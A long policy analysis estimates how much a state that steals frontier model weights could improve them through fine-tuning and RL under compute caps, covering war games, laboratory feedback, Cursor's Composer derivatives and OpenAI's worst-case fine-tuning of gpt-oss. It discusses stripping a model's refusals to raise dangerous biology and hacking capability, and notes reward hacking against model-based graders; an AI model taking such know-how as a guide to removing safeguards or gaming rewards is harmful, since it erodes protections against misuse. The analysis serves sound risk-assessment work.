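Games give quick scores for negotiation. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players form alliances, break them and move at the same time. Meta's program Cicero became its best-known AI player in 2022. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a language model that beat Cicero after training on about 1.5% as much data. An older program played the games, a search method estimated the value of each move, and the language model learned to prefer the more valuable moves.

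This is good evidence that a pretrained model can learn a complicated strategic game with little compute. But Xu and colleagues used the version without communication, so their model learned to coordinate through its moves, not to persuade. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites earlier work in which models negotiated better after playing against copies of themselves and getting feedback. A thief could generate millions of such games.

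A model trained this way learns what works on its opponents, which are usually other models. Real negotiators answer to voters, ministers or generals, may not know their own side's final position, and can walk away. The game also has to assign a value to each outcome, but in a real trade dispute the two sides may not agree on what they are trading. *TradeWar* (2026), a test of trade negotiation between AI agents, describes its environment as a research tool that does not predict real negotiations and is not meant for policy advice.

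### Why winning a war game is not winning a war

A war game's rules determine which moves win. An extreme example is the game in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), where two fictional nations compete for a resource and only one has nuclear weapons. A launch eliminates the other side and ends the game, so it is always the best move. The designers chose this rule to test whether the language a model reasons in affects its decision. If a thief used the game's score as an RL reward, the model would learn to launch every time. It would learn nothing about allies, fallout or what happens after a launch, which the game doesn't include.

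More elaborate games have the same problem, though it is less obvious. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In games without a deadline, Claude won every match against the other models and GPT-5.2 won none. In games with a deadline, Claude's win rate fell to 33% and GPT-5.2's rose to 75%. Each rate comes from a dozen games or fewer, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the reversal is large. A thief who used RL to reinforce whatever won the open-ended games might end up with a model that loses when time is short, and no one can be sure in advance which kind of game a real crisis will resemble.

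Professional war games often rely on a human referee to decide whether a move succeeds, and an AI model can do the same job thousands of times a day. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI referees judge the same 378 actions twice with the same dice rolls. The second judgment changed 3 to 6% of the results when the referee could only adjust a target set by the rulebook, and 14 to 16% when it ruled freely. In RL, about one score in seven from a freely ruling referee would therefore change if the same referee judged the action again. Epstein measured only consistency, so rulings that stayed the same could still be wrong.

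Some tests give no scores. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios written by experts. It has no answer key because there is nothing to check an answer against. When a model was asked each question five times, it gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Training could make a model more consistent, but nobody could tell whether its answers were right.

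A war game can still help planners notice a forgotten supply line or an option they had not considered. Its results might even mislead in a predictable direction. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis that highly abstract computer games produce more escalation because they hide the human consequences. Testing whether a game's score predicts success in war would require many real wars fought with plans the game had scored, but strategists have only a few, very different wars to compare. Engineers, by contrast, can check an engine simulator against thousands of running engines.

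### Military tasks that a simulator can score

Some military tasks are much closer to engineering. In air combat, the laws of flight are well known and each engagement lasts minutes. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) studied the use of AI in air combat through a public program called Air Combat Evolution. In August 2020, an AI agent that the American company Heron Systems had trained with RL beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The simulator gave the agent its opponent's exact position, which an agent flying a real aircraft would have to work out from sensor data.

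DARPA then moved to real aircraft. In 2023 AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout. DARPA counted 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The agents trained mostly in simulation, but real flights were needed to find the simulator's errors. The agents were specialized control programs, not large language models, so a stolen language model would be more useful for writing the simulator and training code than for flying.

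Logistics and scheduling are easier to grade. A program can add up the fuel, trucks and hours that a supply plan needs and check that no truck is in two places at once. The score is reliable only if the data are accurate, and an enemy may destroy a bridge that the plan depends on. But a state has records from exercises and peacetime operations, so it can test and correct the model regularly.

Finding software flaws also gives clear feedback, since a program can run the software and check whether it fails. Like the security exercises discussed earlier, this task suits RL well, though the developer of a 2026 model has probably already done similar training.

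### Campaign planning and deterrence

Campaign planning seems suited to simulation, and researchers have built simulators for it. In *IFPV* (2026), AI agents write operational plans and a combat simulator tests them. The simulator models movement, weapon range, random hits and damage, while an opposing model reacts to the plan. Such a simulator can reveal that a unit would arrive late or be out of range. It is much weaker on morale, a commander who panics, or an ally who refuses to take part, because someone has to write those into the rules.

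If one plan would succeed 60% of the time and another 50%, planners would need about 390 trials of each to have an 80% chance of telling them apart. A simulator can run all 780 trials in an afternoon, but a state can't repeat a real campaign that many times. Large field exercises help only a little, because a state that holds ten a year gets only ten scores a year.

Feedback on deterrence is harder still to obtain. If a rival doesn't attack, the threat may have worked, or the rival may never have planned to attack. Even a perfect historical record would not settle which, so more cases would not be enough to solve the problem. A model could study every known crisis and give sensible advice, but a thief would have no reliable reward for training it further.

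### Chemistry and biology on a computer

A program can instantly check answers to some chemistry tasks, for example by counting the atoms in a proposed molecule to confirm that they match a requested formula. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) introduces ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model. Its developers alternated between RL on tasks with verifiable rewards and distillation from successful behavior. The trained model solved many chemistry questions that models without this kind of reasoning could not.

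The developers warn that ether0 may not generalize far beyond its training tasks. They trained it mainly on organic molecules written as text strings and don't expect it to do well on crystal structures, for example. The result suggests that RL can improve a model at chemistry tasks whose answers can be checked quickly and reliably, but each new kind of task may need its own grader.

When experiments are scarce, researchers sometimes use one model's predictions to train another. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, is the best-known success. DeepMind first trained a version on structures measured in laboratories, used it to predict about 350,000 more, and added its confident predictions to the training data. The final model was more accurate than one trained on measured structures alone.

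This worked because AlphaFold 2 was trained on decades of careful measurements and researchers could test it on structures it had not seen. Where such measurements are missing, predictions can't fully replace them. A thief who uses a prediction model as the grader risks reward hacking. Even a correct shape doesn't guarantee that a protein will behave as expected in a living cell.

### Laboratory feedback

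Most biological questions eventually need an experiment. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biology with mathematics, where a computer can often check a proposed answer immediately and at almost no cost. Biological tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only partial information. Living cells vary, materials differ between batches, and an experiment can fail because the idea was wrong or because somebody made a small mistake. If the only feedback is that the experiment failed, an RL program can't distinguish between these causes and may discourage a good idea.

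Hands-on skill is another obstacle. Experienced scientists notice when a sample looks wrong or an instrument sounds odd, but they rarely write such things down, so a model that learns from text misses much of what they know. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review, describes a test in which AI agents operated an atomic-force microscope, an instrument that maps a surface with a tiny probe. Agents that did well on questions about the field were not reliably competent in the laboratory. Assessors should also be careful about inferring a model's practical ability from a biology exam.

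Automated laboratories could shorten the wait. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models to Eve, a robot scientist, which then proposed questions about brewer's yeast, recommended experiments and evaluated the results with little human help. Sina's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Shanghai Jiao Tong University's AutoDNA coordinated more than 20 types of instruments through over 11,000 experimental steps. This is a substantial advance on earlier automated systems, which mostly worked on narrow tasks with simple equipment.

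But an experiment with a thousand steps may produce only one result to score. People also still have to keep the machines working. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run around the clock while students repair the robots remotely. Existing systems also work within a fixed set of instruments and materials, and a model trained on one system may not do well on another.

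Suppose a future automated laboratory could score 1,000 different attempts a day. Scoring the 250,000 long attempts that the example model could make under the strictest cap would take 250 days, or about two years if noise meant each test had to be run three times. Feedback would then limit a thief roughly as much as the cap does. If a treaty relies on slow biological testing to restrain a thief, its parties should review that assumption as automation improves.

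Automated laboratories can also improve an AI system without any training. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes an agent that stores what it learned from earlier trials and looks it up in later ones. Its main example is the routine task of adjusting a solution to a chosen acidity. Like other scaffolding, this memory falls outside a training cap.

### Help that needs no further training

Slow feedback limits how much a thief can improve a stolen model, but the model can still be useful. A frontier model has learned from a huge amount of science, history and military writing, and it can reason about new problems. It might spot a mistake in a calculation, summarize a thousand documents or suggest which of ten experiments to run first. Zitnik notes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems.

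Better general reasoning may help more than RL on the task itself, and the clearest evidence for this comes from forecasting. Thinking Machines reports that Mantic's system beat most professional forecasters in a leading tournament in autumn 2025, using models not fine-tuned for forecasting. Alexander estimates that general models are only about six months behind specialized forecasting systems.

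This is a strong objection to the view that poor reward signals make these fields safe. A state with capable scientists or planners could benefit greatly from the stolen model on the first day, and no cap on later training would prevent that. But the source model could give the same help, so the objection is more about how harmful a theft would be than about whether the thief could overtake the developer.

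### The limit in each field

The ratings below are rough judgments for a stolen 2026 frontier model.

| Task | Source and speed of feedback | Match with reality | Main limit on further improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term forecasting | Past events at once, new ones in days to months | Good, if answers don't leak | Number of varied, well-written questions |
| Choosing between policies | Only the chosen policy has an outcome, often after years | Poor, because the alternatives remain unknown | No score for what the state didn't do |
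| Negotiation | Games in minutes, real talks in months or years | Good for the game, uncertain for people | Realistic opponents and goals |
| Crisis strategy and deterrence | War games in minutes to hours, real crises rarely | Mostly untested | No reliable score |
| Air combat | Simulator in minutes, test flights in weeks | Good after correction by real flights | Accuracy of the simulator |
| Logistics and scheduling | A program in seconds to minutes | Good in peacetime, weaker in war | Quality of the state's data |
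| Finding software flaws | Running the software, in seconds to hours | Good | Supply of hard tasks, and the developer's earlier training |
| Campaign planning | Simulator in minutes to hours, a few exercises a year | Fair for movement and supply, poor for human behavior | Too few real cases to check the simulator |
| Chemistry on a computer | A program or prediction model, in seconds | Good for simple properties, uncertain for others | Range and accuracy of the graders |
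| Laboratory biology | Experiments in days to months | Good but noisy | Number of experiments, and hands-on skill |

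## Open-weight derivatives that beat their base models or rivals

Companies and universities regularly download weights that somebody else trained and try to improve the model without the original developer's data, graders or staff. A thief would do the same in secret. Most of the experiments described so far isolate one effect in a small model, whereas a derivative that a company sells reflects everything its team could do with the weights.

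Developers have reasons to welcome derivatives of their open-weight models. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI ran short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscriptions. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organizations run and modify the model on their own chips.

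A thief would be in a position more like that of an outsider improving an open-weight model than that of a developer improving its own released model, as DeepSeek did with V4-Flash. For each case, an assessor needs to know the starting model, the FLOP added, and the scores before and after, measured with the same software. It also matters whether a stronger model served as teacher and whether the model improved in more than one field.

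### How Cursor turned Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2

Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent, released Composer 2 in March 2026. It built the model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. The checkpoint Moonshot published had already been through RL, according to the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Cursor therefore seems to have started from a finished model, as many thieves of model weights would, unless its commercial arrangement gave it access to an earlier checkpoint.

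Cursor continued pretraining the model on a large dataset of mostly code, fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks, then ran RL. It never trained on the same RL prompt twice. On long jobs, the model learned to summarize its work so far and continue from the summary. The final score applied to the summaries as well as the code, so training discouraged summaries that left out important information. Cursor also ran a second copy of the product's servers so the model could train with the tools it would have in the product.

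The main text of the *Composer 2 Technical Report* mentions no outside model as a teacher. It compares Composer 2 with its base model and its rivals on three tests. CursorBench uses tasks from the company's engineers, SWE-bench Multilingual uses bugs from public software in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench uses tasks done from a command line.

| Model and setup | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
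|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, Cursor's setup | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, as Moonshot reported | – | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 2, Cursor's setup | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4, Cursor's setup | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

In Cursor's setup, its model beats Kimi K2.5 by 25 points on CursorBench, 14 on Terminal-Bench and 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. But Kimi K2.5 had never trained with Cursor's tools, and it scored higher in Moonshot's setup. Measured against Moonshot's figures, the gain on Terminal-Bench drops to 11 points and the gain on SWE-bench Multilingual falls almost to zero. Cursor describes the two models as similar on SWE-bench Multilingual.

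Other models also lost points in Cursor's setup, though not equally. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi K2.5 scored 7.9 points below its developer's figure, and GLM-5, another Chinese model, scored 6.4 below. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 2 points. Part of the gain from Cursor's training therefore came from familiarity with Cursor's software. That familiarity is useful to Cursor's customers, but an assessor should not count all of it as new coding ability. Terminal-Bench gives the best single estimate of the real gain, since Composer 2 leads its base there by at least 11 points whichever figure one uses.

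CursorBench is harder to interpret. Cursor has good reasons for building its own test. Public tasks leak into training data, and they are also much smaller. The median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and its request is much shorter and vaguer. But the tasks come from the same company, product and kind of work as the training, and outsiders can't rerun the test. Kimi K2.5's score of 36.0 was the lowest in the comparison, below Cursor's first Composer model, so it probably understates what K2.5 could do with some adjustment to the setup.

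GPT-5.4's Terminal-Bench score also understates its ability because OpenAI's safety filters blocked five of the tasks, which Cursor scored as zero.

### Composer 2.5

In May 2026 Cursor released a second derivative of the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Cursor used many more artificial tasks and changed how the model learned from mistakes. In an attempt with hundreds of tool calls, one call to a tool that doesn't exist barely affects the final reward, so ordinary RL hardly corrects it. Cursor added a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities for its next words. It then trained the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. Because the model was in effect its own teacher, a thief could use the method too.

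| Model | CursorBench 3.1 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 52.2 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2 | 79.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8 | 80.5 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3 | 77.8 | 82.7 |

The figures come from Cursor, which used its rivals' own reported scores for the two public tests. Composer 2.5's score on CursorBench 3.1 can't be compared with Composer 2's 61.3, which came from a version with easier tasks. On CursorBench 3.1, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher than Composer 2.5 at their highest reasoning settings and lower at their default settings. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 beat GPT-5.5 and nearly matched Opus 4.7. The claim that it had caught up with the leading closed models doesn't hold on Terminal-Bench, where GPT-5.5 led by 13 points.

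Outside tests put Composer 2.5 in about the same place. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third on an index of coding agents, with 63 points, behind Opus 4.7 with 67 and GPT-5.5 with 65. Those two ran in their own developers' tools at high reasoning settings, and Composer 2.5 beat both when they ran in Cursor's tool instead. It also came first on one of the index's three parts, a set of difficult software repairs, and cost about a tenth as much per task as Opus 4.7.

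An outsider can therefore take a finished model that is well behind the leaders and bring it close to them in one field, and ahead of them on some tasks. But both of Cursor's models trailed the best closed model on most of the tests, so neither is an example of an outsider starting at the frontier and moving beyond it.

### What the training cost

Cursor has disclosed shares of the compute used for its Composer models, but not the total amounts. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) notes that Cursor left Kimi out of the Composer 2 launch announcement. After users noticed references to Kimi in the model, Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, posted that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base (reproduced in Dataconomy). Cursor says its own training accounted for 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, which leaves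 15% for Kimi.

Moonshot's token counts make it possible to turn these shares into FLOP. *Kimi K2.5* describes 15 trillion tokens of text for the older Kimi K2, another 15 trillion of mixed text and images for K2.5, and about 0.7 trillion in a final stage on longer material. With 32 billion active parameters and the usual 6N per token:

6 × 32 billion × 30.7 trillion ≈ 5.9×10^24 FLOP

If that was a quarter of Composer 2's total, Cursor added three times as much, or 1.8×10^25 FLOP. For Composer 2.5, it added 85/15 times as much, or 3.3×10^25 FLOP. The Composer 2.5 figure is over 300 times the strictest cap and about three times the middle one, but a thirtieth of the loosest.

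These estimates are probably high. Cursor may have counted only K2.5's own training compute and not the older K2's, which would halve both figures. It may also have measured chip time rather than FLOP. In that case, if its chips averaged a quarter of their pretraining speed during RL, its added FLOP would be a quarter of the first estimate.

| What the shares might mean | Added for Composer 2 | Added for Composer 2.5 |
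|---|---|---|
| FLOP, with both Kimi stages in the base | 1.8×10^25 | 3.3×10^25 |
| FLOP, with only K2.5's own stage | 9×10^24 | 1.7×10^25 |
| Chip time, with both stages | 4.4×10^24 | 8.4×10^24 |
| Chip time, with only K2.5's own stage | 2.3×10^24 | 4.3×10^24 |

The dates give some reason to prefer the lower rows. Moonshot's technical report on K2.5 is dated February 2, 2026, and Composer 2 was out by March 20. To perform 1.8×10^25 FLOP in seven weeks, Cursor would have needed more than 10,000 H100s running continuously at 40% of top speed. It had faster chips, NVIDIA B300s, and used low-precision arithmetic for much of the work, so the figure is not impossible. But by the 8N formula, that much compute would cover 70 trillion tokens of RL, more than twice as many as in all of Kimi K2.5's pretraining. Attention uses extra compute in long attempts, so the number of tokens would be lower, perhaps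 by several times. I would still guess that Robinson was talking about chip time.

Cursor could not have complied with the strictest cap, 10^23 FLOP, since even the lowest estimate for Composer 2 is more than 20 times that. The uncertainty matters much more for a cap of 10^25 FLOP, which Composer 2.5 exceeded by the first two readings and stayed within by the other two.

According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor used chips in three regions for the run, so inspectors should keep in mind that a large RL run need not be concentrated at one site.

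### Applying the Cursor case to the example model

Kimi K2.5 is smaller than the example model, so Cursor's FLOP total needs to be scaled, and there are two sensible ways to do that.

An assessor could assume the same number of added training tokens. The example model has about three times as many active parameters, so each token takes about three times as much compute. Repeating Composer 2.5's added training would take between 1.3×10^25 and 1.0×10^26 FLOP, and even the low estimate exceeds the middle cap. Repeating Composer 2's would take between 7×10^24 and 5.5×10^25 FLOP, which might just fit under that cap.

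The alternative is to keep the ratio of added compute to original training compute the same. Cursor spent three times the base's training compute on Composer 2 and nearly six times on Composer 2.5. For the example model, with 5×10^25 FLOP of original training, that means 1.5×10^26 and 2.8×10^26 FLOP. Only the loosest cap would allow either. This makes sense if a model that has had more training needs proportionately more to improve noticeably, as diminishing returns suggest. I find the first method more natural for RL on a new kind of task, and the second for a thief who is continuing what the developer already did.

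A cap of 10^23 FLOP would have limited Cursor to between 0.6% and 4% of the compute it added for Composer 2. That would have been enough for a serious RL run of about 2 million attempts of 200,000 tokens each by the 8N formula, or several hundred thousand once attention is included. The technical report describes steady improvement throughout RL, including in the best of several attempts, but Cursor hasn't published scores that would show how much came from the first few percent of training. The model probably gained some of its familiarity with Cursor's tools early, since learning which tools exist doesn't take millions of attempts.

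Comparing the two releases doesn't settle the matter either. Composer 2.5 used almost twice as much added compute as Composer 2. It gained a further 7.6 points on Terminal-Bench, about half of Composer 2's gain in Cursor's setup, and 6.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, not much less than Composer 2's gain. The Terminal-Bench result would be a clear sign of diminishing returns if Cursor had changed only the compute, but it also changed the tasks and the training method.

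### Smaller derivatives

Derivatives that used far less compute are common, and earlier sections cited several as evidence about particular methods. Listing their compute side by side makes it easier to compare with a cap. The first three estimates apply the 6N formula to one pass over the specialist text, so further passes or fine-tuning would raise them.

| Derivative | Starting model | Added FLOP | Before and after | Stronger teacher? |
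|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense model of Park and colleagues | Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 6×10^18 per pass | 72.0% to 86.0% on defense questions | Unclear, since an automated process wrote the examples |
| Harvey and Engram's law-firm model | Qwen3.8-27B | 1.6×10^19 per pass | Met over 15% more grading criteria | Unclear |
| German medical model of Doll and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 4×10^20 per pass | 0.26 to 0.46 against a model twice its size | No, web text |
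| AlphaBet forecaster | GLM-4.5-Air | Far below 10^23 | 41.6% to 50.5% accuracy | No, real outcomes |
| Mantic's forecaster | gpt-oss-120b | Far below 10^23 | 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale of 100 | No, real outcomes |
| Harvey's document reviewer | GLM-5.2 | Not published | 46.1% to 60.1% of grading criteria | No, its own best attempts |

Calculating the forecasters' exact compute would require the number and length of their attempts, but runs of this kind use far less compute than the strictest cap allows. GLM-4.5-Air has 12 billion active parameters, so it would have had to write about a billion tokens on each of AlphaBet's 1,028 events to use 10^23 FLOP. The same reasoning applies to Mantic's run, which used about ten times as many events and a smaller model.

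A strict compute cap would have stopped Cursor, but not the two forecasters or any of the models trained on specialist text. Each of these teams improved the model it started with, and both forecasters caught up with much stronger rivals.

In the published tests, all six gains are confined to one kind of work. Only Park and colleagues' case includes a useful check on other work, and there the average on general tests fell slightly. That drop is small compared with the 14-point gain in the target field, but the result isn't a general improvement.

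An assessor can learn little from these cases about a run of about 10^23 FLOP on a large, finished model, which MIRI's draft would allow. ProRL and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra are closer comparisons. ProRL used 16,000 chip-hours, which is between 6×10^21 and 2.3×10^22 FLOP if the chips were H100s running at 10% to 40% of top speed, and is a lot of training for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a much larger derivative of one of Meta's Llama models, used roughly 10^23 FLOP for its reasoning training. Both projects added reasoning to models from a period when developers did less reasoning training themselves, so someone who steals a 2026 model should expect a smaller improvement from the same compute.

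A model can also beat a famous rival without being good at the task. With only about 1.6×10^19 FLOP, Afifi and colleagues' forecaster beat a famous rival, but it still did worse than answering 50% every time.

### Was there more room in these models than in a stolen one?

The base models in these cases were good, but none was the best model available when the outsiders started work. Kimi K2.5 scored 50.8 on Terminal-Bench at a time when OpenAI reported 62.2 for GPT-5.2. A large improvement over such a base can consist mostly of catching up with better models that already existed.

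Moonshot also appears to have stopped training well before its methods stopped producing gains. *Kimi K2.5* shows scores on image tasks still rising as RL compute increased. That training even improved results on text, raising K2.5's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 84.3% to 86.4%.

Moonshot itself then improved on K2.5, releasing *Kimi K2.6* in April 2026. According to Moonshot's page accompanying the weights, K2.6 has the same architecture as K2.5. It scored higher than K2.5 on all 33 measures in Moonshot's comparison. The gains were large for agents that use software (from 27.8 to 50.0 on the Toolathlon test) and small where K2.5 was already near the top, as on a 2026 math competition (from 95.8 to 96.4). Scores also rose on graduate-level science, web research and questions about images.

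This is evidence of general improvement, and nothing comparable exists for Cursor's models because Cursor published only coding results. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists text as Composer 2.5's only input, although Kimi K2.5 could also take images and video. Cursor may have had no use for the other abilities, and they may have survived its training. Without tests, an assessor should treat Composer as evidence only that an outsider can build an excellent specialist model.

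A stolen frontier model would probably have less room to improve. Developers of 2026 frontier models spend heavily on RL for coding and agents, the areas in which Composer and K2.6 gained most. A thief could still find fields the developer had neglected, and a state has more reason than Cursor to look in weapons testing or code-breaking rather than web development. Composer's gain is therefore a poor predictor of how much a thief could improve a stolen model's coding, but a reasonable guide to what a strong team could do in a field the developer had barely touched.

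### Teachers, chosen tests and paying customers

Help from stronger models is hard to rule out completely. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Cursor did not disclose its training data or the model that created its artificial tasks. A stronger model can pass on knowledge by writing tasks and tests, even if nobody trains on its answers. If a derivative has learned from a better model, its results are little evidence that derivatives can surpass the frontier.

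Cursor disclosed how its setups differed, and outside testers confirmed most of what it reported, which is more than many developers offer. But companies also choose which results to publish, and few announce a derivative that turned out worse than its base. An assessor who averages the published gains will therefore overestimate the gain for a typical team.

Cursor had help that a thief would not. Moonshot called the arrangement an authorized commercial partnership in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and the hosting company Fireworks AI supplied computing for the RL. Moonshot had also published K2.5's architecture. Many programmers also use Cursor's product every day, and Cursor says it trains on their real interactions and releases an improved checkpoint several times a day. Few states could collect comparable feedback from people doing ordinary coding, though an army or a power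 company might in its own field.

The technical work was still difficult. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes number formats that made RL collapse, in one case only after about a hundred training steps. Cursor had already trained two Composer models by then, so a state without that experience should expect some runs to fail before one succeeds.

In some respects the comparison understates what a thief could do. A state might have more chips and engineers than Cursor, and it could use secret data. Cursor penalized needlessly long answers and trained for style, but a state would not need its model to be cheap to run or pleasant to use. The most successful military derivatives may also be unknown outside the government.

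### How long the lead lasted

Composer 2 led Moonshot's best model for about a month. Each company's scores in the table come from that company's own setup, so small differences mean little.

| Release in 2026 | Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| By early February | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 50.8 | 73.0 |
| March | Composer 2 (Cursor) | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| April | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 66.7 | 76.7 |
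| May | Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | 69.3 | 79.8 |

Cursor retook the lead because it could keep adding compute. If a treaty had capped the total training compute used after it took effect, Cursor's first model would have used much or all of the allowance, but Cursor could have kept training under a cap on each run.

Moonshot's later releases were harder to match with post-training. Its coding model, Kimi K2.7-Code, needed about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than K2.6, according to SemiAnalysis. In July, it released Kimi K3, a new model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* presents as the company's most capable yet. A further round of post-training produced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index. This strongly suggests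 that post-training can raise a model above a frontier rival on a broad measure, but the team that did it had also built the base model.

Cursor decided not to rely on other companies' weights. When it announced Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Their first joint release came in July (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor (2026) named access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips as a main benefit. If Composer 2.5 took about 4×10^25 FLOP including its base, ten times that is 4×10^26. A state bound by either of the two lower caps could not do a training run that large and would have to wait for another model to steal.

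## Fine-tuning tests that measure worst-case capability

Outsiders can see how good Composer is, but not how much compute each gain took, or how capable Cursor could have made Kimi K2.5 in a field where it had no commercial reason to improve it. A developer can find out both for its own model before publishing the weights, by training a copy to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field and measuring the result.

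Developers can't recall weights once they are out, so they have a reason to test what a model could do after someone fine-tunes it for harm. Testing only the version intended for release shows what users get from a model that still refuses some requests, but not what a determined team could make of it. OpenAI calls fine-tuning a model for harm in order to test it *malicious fine-tuning*. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of what thieves could do with stolen weights, since the testers start from a finished model, add a limited amount of training and run the same tests before and after.

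### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a worst-case fine-tuning test in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has skilled engineers, a strong RL system, specialist data and millions of dollars to spend on chips, but who cannot build such a model from scratch. Many states that might steal a model roughly fit this description.

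The imagined attacker's budget is in dollars, not FLOP. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, or 1.8×10^23 to 7×10^23 FLOP at 10% to 40% of peak speed. $10 million buys ten times that. The attacker could therefore exceed the strictest cap but would stay under the middle one.

The team continued training a nearly finished version of the model with the RL software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. It also made a version that no longer refused requests but had no specialist training, to separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of that training.

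| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Training | RL with web browsing, on public, in-house and artificial questions | RL with a command line and web browsing, on 264 security exercises |
| Tests | Four used by OpenAI and four run with SecureBio, a nonprofit | Harder exercises kept out of training, and five simulated networks |
| Main comparison models | o3 without refusals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | o3 |
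| Change from training | Large on several tests | Slight, and within the margin of error |
| Result against o3 | One point ahead on one OpenAI test, behind on the other three, and about level on SecureBio's | Level or behind on every test |

Fine-tuning improved the model's biology capability less than the scores suggest. On one set of long-form questions, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and using the browser better. The fine-tuned model still scored below experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had built training data for that skill.

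In hacking, the original model already answered everything, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much either, and the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases. Most of its failures were due to general competence, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach too early, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on that kind of work. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger internal model's successful attempts brought no improvement, and no other method the team tried added more than four points.

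Repetition was also a poor substitute for skill. Tries by the same model tend to fail in the same way, so Wallace and colleagues adjusted the usual formula for at least one success in k tries:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that one try succeeds, and α measures how independent the tries are, with α = 1 meaning fully independent. Based on the paper's own fitted curve, the model would need an estimated 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level set. If α were 0.5, those 367 tries would be worth only about 19 independent ones.

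OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field. High, the level below "Critical", covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the best open model in biology, but not by much. On SecureBio's tests it beat DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing by 3 to 5 points. The other open models had not received the same fine-tuning, so the true difference was probably smaller.

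OpenAI had to decide whether publishing the weights would make the world more dangerous, so it was right to compare the model with other open models. That comparison matters much less for theft. A state steals a frontier model because no public model is as good, so the useful comparison is between the same model before and after further training. By that measure, an exceptionally well-equipped team got a modest gain in biology and almost none in hacking.

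### Few developers have repeated it

Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported this kind of test before release. There is also no standard procedure for such tests. Researchers measure an attacker's effort in different units, such as tokens, training steps, compute or working time, and results change with the training settings, so two studies of the same model can be hard to compare.

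Governments now test open models quickly and carefully, but they test them as released. In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, then probably the most capable open model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as equal overall to GPT-5.2, a closed model from six months earlier. CAISI did not remove the model's trained refusals, so it calls its findings on misuse a lower bound.

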